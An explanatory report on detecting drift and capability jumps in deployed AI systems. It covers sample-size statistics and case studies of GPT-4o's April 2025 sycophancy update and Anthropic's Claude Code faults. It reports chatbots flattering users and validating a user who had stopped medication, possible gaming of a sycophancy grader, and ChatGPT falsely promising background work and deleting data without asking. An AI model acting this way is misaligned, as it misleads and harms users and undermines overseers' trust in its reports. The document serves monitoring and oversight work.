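# Detecting behavioural drift and capability jumps in deployed AI systems

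## Drift, capability jumps and what a baseline measures

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI system responds to the same kind of input, whatever the cause. A capability jump is a gain in what AI models can do that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted. Both make old test results out of date. A developer usually tests a language model before releasing it, and the results describe the system as it was when tested. The developer may later train the model further, rewrite its instructions or move it to different hardware, and within months it releases a successor with nearly the same name.

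Detecting drift requires a baseline, a record of the system's past behaviour to compare with its present behaviour. A capability jump is instead measured against the trend in earlier models' scores. If each new model in a series has gained two points on a test, another two-point gain is ordinary progress, but a fifteen-point gain is a jump.

One monitoring programme has to look for both drift and capability jumps, partly because a single release can bring both. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal to measure AI systems with methods from psychological testing, warns that a model's benchmark accuracy may rise while it copes worse with users who pressure it, and that a model may invent fewer facts but refuse more requests. The two kinds of check also miss different things. Drift checks tend to reuse questions that the old system could handle. If the old model failed every task of some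 kind, testers reasonably drop those tasks as uninformative, so nobody notices when a new model starts to succeed at them. Checks for capability jumps happen around big releases, so they miss faults that develop in the serving software between those releases.

### Where a deployed system can change

The model itself is a large file of numbers, called weights, that does not change on its own, but people use a larger system that includes it. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the variation in such systems by the layer where it enters and ask what a tester can do to keep each layer constant. The table follows the same idea with a slightly different set of layers.

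| Layer | Example of a change | Holding it still |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further and keeps the name | Request a dated version, if the provider offers one |
| System prompt (standing instructions before the user's message) | An operator adds a rule about when to refuse | Save the prompt and reuse it; outsiders often cannot see it |
| Harness (software that manages the model's context, tools and settings) | A search tool returns different documents | Freeze the documents, memory and tool list; replay recorded tool results |
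| Serving hardware and software | The provider moves to another type of chip | Feasible on one's own machines, seldom on a provider's |
| Users and their inputs | New customers arrive with harder requests | Ask a fixed set of questions |

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, belongs in the first row. Customers will find the rows hard to tell apart because they see only a model's public name and its answers, and the name can stay the same through a change in any row.

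Changes in the harness deserve more suspicion than they usually get. With better tools, the same weights may complete tasks they previously could not, so a capability test run in last year's harness can understate what today's system can do, even if nobody has retrained the model.

### A changed system or a changed crowd

When a system's average score falls, the system may have changed or the people using it may have. Statisticians had terms for a version of this problem long before chatbots. Write X for the inputs that a model receives and y for the correct label. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, defines data drift as a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, and concept drift as a change in P(y|X), the relation between an input and its correct label. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, give tax law as an example of a changed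 relation: after a reform, the features that mark a taxpayer as compliant are no longer the same. (Usage is loose. Webb and colleagues, like the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), apply "concept drift" to any change in inputs and labels taken together.)

Both terms come from a setting in which the model is fixed and the world around it changes. In a deployed language model, the system itself may change. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) makes this point and adds that drift can also enter through retrieval, tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. This report therefore uses Q(r|x) for the probability that the system gives response r to input x, and defines behavioural drift as a change in Q. A new population of users changes P(X) but can leave Q unchanged.

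An average over live traffic mixes changes in the system with changes in the tasks it receives. Suppose a coding assistant completes 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. If two thirds of its tasks are easy, its overall success rate is 80%. If the easy share drops to 57%, the overall rate falls to 77%, even though the assistant has not changed.

A fixed set of questions removes the ambiguity because the mix of inputs stays the same. But unlike live traffic, fixed questions give no information about new kinds of requests. A team with only live traffic can sort requests by type and compare success rates within each type. In the example, both rates would be unchanged.

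The correct answers and the grader also have to stay the same. If a shop rewrites its returns policy, the correct answer to a question about that policy changes, and a system that repeats the old answer has not drifted. Many teams grade with an AI judge, a model that labels or scores another model's responses, and an update to the judge can look just like drift in the system under test.

### Why an unchanged model varies

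The same question can produce different answers even when every layer is fixed. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model computes each new token from the text so far, so an early difference can alter everything after it. In an agent, a system that calls tools and acts on the results, the difference can also change which actions it takes. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that, given the same message, may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another and recommend a human colleague in a third.

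A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so one would expect identical answers to the same request. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines. He gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

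The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers at limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add. Because batch size depends on how busy the server is, a user's answer does too, very slightly. When He substituted routines that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. In a separate speed test, those routines took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

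The rounding usually makes no visible difference. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports negligible effects on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant effects between 0.2 and 0.8, where several continuations are plausible. A long answer contains many such tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) observes that regression suites, the old tests that engineers rerun after an update, assume that the same prompt always gives the same output at temperature 0. A suite that flags every altered word will therefore raise false alarms when the system hasn't changed.

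Setting the temperature to 0 is also a poor way to reduce noise in the measurements. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless temperature 0 is the setting under study, because it changes the behaviour being measured. It can also increase the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot remove. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions, and switching to temperature 0 triples this part of the variance.

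### The comparison as a statistical test

A baseline measures a spread of behaviour, so each comparison with it is a statistical test. A system that completed 160 of 200 tasks last month and 154 this month may not have changed. The drop is evidence of a change only if it is larger than an unchanged system would often produce by chance.

The false alarm rate of such a test is how often it reports a change when nothing has changed. Its power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. Continuous monitoring also has a detection delay, which is the time between a change and the alarm it triggers. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes or detects them later. The way to improve all three at once is to collect more data.

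Researchers conventionally accept a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, trace the second figure to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who treated a false positive as about four times as serious as a miss. That weighting suited behavioural research but is hard to defend for an AI system that could do damage, where a false alarm may take an afternoon to investigate and a miss may be much more serious. Naqvi and colleagues allow for a power of 90% or 95% where a miss would have severe consequences.

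With the conventional values, the approximate number of tasks for comparing two success rates, p1 before and p2 after, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

in each group. The bracket measures how much single results scatter. The two constants come from the normal curve: chance alone pushes the gap beyond 1.96 standard errors, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time, and the extra 0.84 places 80% of the results of a real change beyond that line. (*Statistical primer*, a 2018 guide, lists these values and uses a slightly different formula for two proportions.)

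Take a fall in task success from 80% to 77%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,937

So the tester needs about 2,900 tasks from before the change and as many from after it. Raising the power to 90% increases that to about 3,900. Smaller changes take far more tasks to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall to 70% takes only 290 tasks per group, while detecting a fall to 79% takes about 25,600. With the 200 tasks per group of the earlier example, the chance of detecting a three-point fall is about 11%.

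Sample size also limits how soon a team can detect a change. A team that grades 500 tasks a day needs six days after the change to fill the second group. It can't avoid this delay by running the same test every morning, because the 5% risk of a false alarm on each test soon adds up.

The formula assumes two separate random samples, but a tester can use fewer questions by putting the same ones to both versions and analysing the difference in score on each, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. In Miller's illustration, which assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' scores and no randomness in the answers themselves, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference, compared with about 1,450 without the pairing. When answers do vary, asking each question several times also helps. With 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces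 the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

A test also needs more questions when they come in groups, as they often do. Several may be about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one, which treats every question as independent. Using the naive figure would cause many false alarms.

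Few published comparisons take this much care. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for such comparisons, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the differences between adjacent models were not statistically significant. Monitoring teams often lack even a baseline to compare against. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists performance baselines and thresholds among the field's gaps.

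A result of "no drift found" needs the same scrutiny as an alarm. With 200 tasks per group, it means only that a fall of about 12 points or more would probably have been detected. Whenever the instrument in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) detects no drift, it reports how much could still be present.

### Change and harm

An alarm from the test shows that two sets of responses differ by more than chance readily explains, but not whether anyone is worse off. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) defines drift between successive versions of a system as the share of requests on which they choose different types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. The paper notes that a value above zero is not in itself a failure, because the new choice may be better. The statistic identifies requests to inspect, but it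 misses cases where both versions answer and only the new answer is wrong. It also seems necessary to compare two runs of the old version first, because an unchanged system will sometimes choose different outcomes from run to run, and the figure means little without that comparison.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. With 100,000 tasks per group, a test will usually detect a fall of half a point, which users may never notice. Most severe failures are rare, so detecting a change in their rate can take a very large sample. If a support agent's rate of unauthorised refunds rises from 1 in 10,000 requests to 3 in 10,000, the formula gives a sample size of nearly 80,000 requests per group to detect the increase (a rough figure, since the normal curve fits such rare events badly). A test on a few thousand requests would detect a modest shift in tone but probably miss the increase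 in refunds.

This is a reason to test directly for the failures that would matter most, instead of waiting for them to appear in general traffic. It is also a reason to have people read the changed responses before deciding what to do about an alarm. Xie lists the usual options, including an audit, a fallback and suspending a feature. The right option depends on what changed in the responses, which a rate doesn't show. If refusals rise from 4% to 7%, for example, the system may be refusing more requests for malware or more requests for help with a tax form.

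## How OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or praised them more than the facts warranted. OpenAI had run its usual checks before release, and most results looked good. The fullest account from inside the company is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds further details.

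### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Complaints started at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more worrying example, in which ChatGPT congratulated a user for speaking the truth after they reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

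OpenAI spent two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic. Late that night the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had detected the problem about three days after the rollout began, which is fast compared with the weeks it took to find three faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in 2026.

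The stopgap change to the system prompt led outsiders to suspect the old prompt, but the fault was in the model's weights, which they could not inspect. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the system prompts from before and after the change (Fortune, 2025), and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared them. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the old instruction as the cause, and that other observers had seen the "vibe" phrase in the prompt for much longer.

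The version that OpenAI restored was also a flawed baseline. It dated from late March, and Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates applied to it too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. They also report that Altman and other leaders received several puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The drift therefore probably began at least a month before OpenAI withdrew the April update.

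Comparing each version only with the one before it is a poor way to catch gradual drift. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each had raised the rate of unwarranted praise by two percentage points, every comparison could have passed even though the rate had risen by ten points in total. A team can guard against this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

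### How the training produced flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

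Testing changes separately can miss their combined effect. In a made-up example, a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 0.4 on each of three new ones. The answer still loses 0.6 points overall if only one new signal is added, but it gains 0.2 if all three are, so training starts to encourage flattery. Only a test of the combined model would show this reversal.

Users' preferences had probably been making GPT-4o more sycophantic for some time. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained the model on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Some employees had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. Training on these comparisons would help explain why the March version also flattered people.

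### What each check measured

Offline evaluations score a new model's answers to fixed sets of questions. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the update did well on them. None measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no earlier score to compare with the new model's. This gap is strange because the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

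A usable test would have needed little data. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 51% to 56% takes about 1,560 posts per version, so this set would have been large enough.

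The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Most of these tests did not check whether the model would flatter a user into a bad decision, because such a user has usually asked for nothing forbidden. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases.

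OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the fault. They know the Model Spec well and spend time talking with each candidate model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that this testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If they are right, the company had identified the problem before the launch. OpenAI weighed the testers' subjective concerns against good scores and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

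OpenAI gave the most weight to scores from an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the others keep the old one. This design handles changes in who uses the system, or for what, well because they affect both groups alike. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between paired responses and usage patterns. The April candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

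The A/B test detected the change but scored it as an improvement, because OpenAI judged the model by the same thumbs-up ratings it had trained the model to earn. A larger trial using the same measure would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### What user ratings can detect

Experiments support the idea that people rate sycophancy highly. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. A dashboard of ratings and return visits would have shown the sycophantic model doing better, but not these last two effects on its users.

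In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real use. They classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have already adopted false beliefs because of the AI. Ratings were well below average where the AI had visibly distorted users' judgments or actions, and many of those users expressed regret, so ratings are decent evidence of harms that people notice.

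Voluntary ratings are harder to interpret as a trend. In the same data, the share of worrying conversations rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models. More vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about basic failures, which would make worrying conversations a larger share of the remaining ratings. Unlike an A/B test, voluntary ratings have no comparison group that could separate these explanations.

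The A/B test scored the update as a success, but the public noticed the sycophancy within days. One likely reason is that flattery is hard to recognise in a single answer, where it may pass for deserved praise. Once people posted their conversations online, everyone could see that ChatGPT praised absurd ideas as enthusiastically as good ones. OpenAI gave another reason in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

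### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the concern is based on testers' impressions and A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B metrics and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and that outsiders had no way to verify them.

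Some evidence came the next month, when OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, and found it 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. This second measurement fixed the main defect in April's testing, because the A/B test now measured sycophancy directly. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if the same grader produced the test results, the model may have learned to score well with that grader.

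OpenAI widened its checks for later releases. By November 2025, with GPT-5.1, it had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for the model that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, describes long test conversations on these subjects in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies. The company also reviewed safety during its online experiments. But the card's safety sections give no sycophancy score, so it is hard for outsiders to continue the comparison that the GPT-5 card began. When OpenAI updated this model four weeks later, it published release notes and a research lead listed sycophancy among the areas improved, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. OpenAI now also estimates before release how often a model will produce disallowed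 content on traffic similar to that from real users.

The promise to block launches is harder to check, because unreleased versions usually leave no public record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does describe alignment tests that could block even internal use of that model, though the company introduced them mainly because of the model's hacking ability. The commercial pressure has also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

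### Searching conversations for worsening mood

All these tests check for faults that someone has already thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for finding unanticipated ones. AI judges review earlier ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood worsens. They then assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour may have caused this, and group similar cases to reveal patterns.

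One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows without asking for clarification or suggesting a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. In another case, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. Mood is therefore a useful starting point but a weak filter. If mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would contain only about 18% of all violations. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates, so the real share could be higher or lower.

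Detection also depends on the quality of the judge. Sheahan tested three OpenAI models as judges on conversations that human experts had scored for severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, both at matching the experts' scores and at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Problems were more common in this test set than in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the alarms in real use would be false. A better judge also finds more violations, so a team that switches to one would have to run it on old conversations before interpreting any increase as drift.

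This method would probably have caught only some of the sycophancy in the April update. OpenAI wrote that the model had also fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions, and some of those conversations would have shown a worsening mood. Conversations in which users found the flattery irritating and said so would have shown it too. But the search would have missed many people who were delighted to hear that their ideas were brilliant. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated went on believing them, and some thanked it.

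To find such cases, the judges would have to read a random sample of conversations regardless of the user's mood, as OpenAI did when it measured sycophancy in GPT-5's A/B tests. A monitoring team could also have people read the responses behind any unexplained rise in approval. Most such rises would reflect real improvements, but in April 2025 a few hours of reading might have given the testers the evidence they lacked for their objection.

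## Why three faults in Claude Code took weeks to find in 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around its models. None of them altered the models' weights or affected developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API. The fullest account is Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, released on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

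### The three changes

| Change | In force | Models | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less thinking before each answer or action |
| Caching bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

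These models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and more reasoning generally gives better results. Claude Code's effort setting controls how much they reason. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Its tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly reduced waiting. Anthropic knowingly accepted that loss but misjudged what users wanted. It explained the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium.

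The caching bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in the conversation as a record of why the model made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour's pause that copy has expired, and the servers must process the whole conversation again. To reduce the cost, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, Claude Code deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

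Anthropic meant the length limit for Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. But the company had found that writing more made Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, so the limit probably cut some useful reasoning. Anthropic gave the same instruction to the two older models.

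### Why detection was slow

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. It had some reason to doubt them. Willison had observed the year before, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) suggested that people might have become used to a tool that once amazed them and started to notice its flaws. Claude had also gained many new users, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026), and more users produce more complaints even if the product stays the same.

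The faults also came and went. Two of them overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and between 10 and 16 April an up-to-date copy of Claude Code had none. Someone who always set the effort to high and started fresh sessions would have had no fault until 16 April, while someone who kept the default and resumed old sessions could have had two at once. Together, their reports would have looked like random complaints.

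The best outside evidence came from people who had kept a baseline. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. It found that Claude Code had shifted from reading files before changing them to editing straight away. An unsigned blog post, *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), reports that the number of files read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis partly misread the data, because Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users without reducing it. That objection applies to estimates of how much the model was thinking, but not to a count of files read and edited. Few users could repeat the count, because Claude Code deleted its logs after 20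 days by default, according to a post on the forum Hacker News by one of the people behind the analysis.

Inside Anthropic, neither everyday use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Many employees used a build for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress it in most command-line sessions, even on public builds. The bug had also passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on the postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, suggested that the tests missed it because a natural test would check that old reasoning disappears after an hour's pause, but not that new reasoning survives the turns that follow.

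Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the length limit. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company did not report how many evaluations it ran or how large they were. If it ran 20 with a 5% false alarm rate, it should expect one false alarm even if nothing had changed. The drop in both models makes chance less likely, but the evidence is still modest. Anthropic reverted the limit immediately, which was sensible because deleting a sentence takes almost no effort.

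This fault was harder to isolate because the limit was introduced on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched models experienced both changes together. Only users who stayed on an older model could compare behaviour before and after the limit without a change of model.

Outside benchmarks had little chance of helping. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs 50 coding tasks a day in Claude Code. The pass rate has to change by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant with one day of data, or by 2.3 points with four weeks of data (1,400 tasks). The length limit lasted only four days, too short to collect that much data. The tracker would probably have missed the caching bug however many tasks it ran, because benchmark tasks don't usually pause for an hour partway through.

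### How aggregate data dilute a fault

A fault that affects only some requests looks smaller in an overall average. Suppose a fault lowers task success from 80% to 77%, but only in one fifth of traffic. Overall success falls to 79.4%, a drop of 0.6 points. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a drop one fifth as large needs about 5² = 25 times as many observations:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1636) / 0.000036 ≈ 70,500

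in each group, instead of about 2,900. (The exact ratio is 24, because results scatter a little less at 79.4% than at 77%.)

The remedy is to monitor by slice, which means separately testing each part of the traffic that might behave differently, such as one model or one version of the client software. Within the affected fifth, the drop is the full three points, and 2,900 tasks from that slice are enough to detect it. A team that samples all traffic at random would have to grade about 14,700 tasks to get that many, which is about a fifth of the 70,500 needed to detect the drop in the overall average.

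Testing slices separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests five independent slices, each at a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 slices it is 64%. Testing each of the five slices at 1% keeps the total near 5%, but raises the number of tasks required per slice from 2,900 to about 4,400. Five slices then take about 22,000 tasks in each period, still less than a third of the number required to test the overall average.

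Choosing the slices is harder than testing them. The caching bug affected sessions that had at some point been idle for over an hour, which is a less obvious way to split the data than by model. Three models, three effort levels, two client versions and a split between fresh and resumed sessions make 36 combinations, and testing each at the 5% significance level would produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time. A better approach is to choose slices based on recent changes. When engineers ship a change that acts on idle sessions, they should compare resumed sessions with fresh ones for the next few weeks.

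Dilution also helps explain why some users were so angry about faults that looked small to the company. Anthropic called the idle sessions a corner case, but in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he did more prompting in them than in new ones.

### The serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had run into the same difficulty seven months earlier in the software and hardware that serve its models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs.

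The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming feature that allowed inputs of up to a million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load across servers made it far worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected more than others because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too.

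A serious fault can be hard to detect in the overall success rate when it affects only a small share of requests. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose success on them fell from 80% to 50%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would drop by 0.24 points, and a test would need nearly 440,000 tasks per group to detect it. With 16% affected, the rate would drop by 4.8 points, and about 1,200 tasks per group would be enough. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would have revealed this 30-point gap at any time, using a few dozen tasks from each.

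The second bug was a wrong setting on one type of chip, starting on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. Anthropic used a fast approximate routine to find the most probable candidates for each token, and the routine sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until late August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or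 disappear, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not say what share of requests the second or third bug affected.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and deployed changes to small "canary" groups first, but these checks missed the faults. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a task could still succeed. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

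Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. A commenter on Hacker News later asked why these had not caught the 2026 faults. The evaluations probably missed them because they queried the model through the API, which bypasses Claude Code's effort default, its handling of old sessions and its system prompt. In 2026 Anthropic could confirm immediately that its API and serving systems were healthy.

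### Remedies and gradual rollout

In April 2026 Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines one at a time to measure each one's effect. This would have caught the length limit, if the evaluation that showed the drop is in the set. Like OpenAI's separate tests of its April 2025 changes, removing lines one at a time can miss a combined effect: if two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing either may change little. Testing a 30-line prompt on three models also takes 90 comparisons, and at a 5% false alarm rate, four or five would show a difference by chance.

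For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic also promised soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release, and gradual rollouts, in which a small share of users gets it first. A gradual rollout limits the harm and, like an A/B test, provides a comparison group over the same days. It can also reveal a fault quickly. If a random 5% of users get the new version, about 1,600 of their tasks are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 77%, because the other group is so large that it adds little noise. This figure assumes that tasks are independent, which is seldom true of tasks from the same user. If the fault affects only a fifth of the tasks, detecting it takes about 37,000, so a gradual rollout still needs monitoring by slice.

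The soak period has to be long enough for the conditions that trigger a fault to occur. A one-hour trial could not have revealed the caching bug. The canary groups of 2025 also show that a small first group is useful only if the checks run on it can detect the fault.

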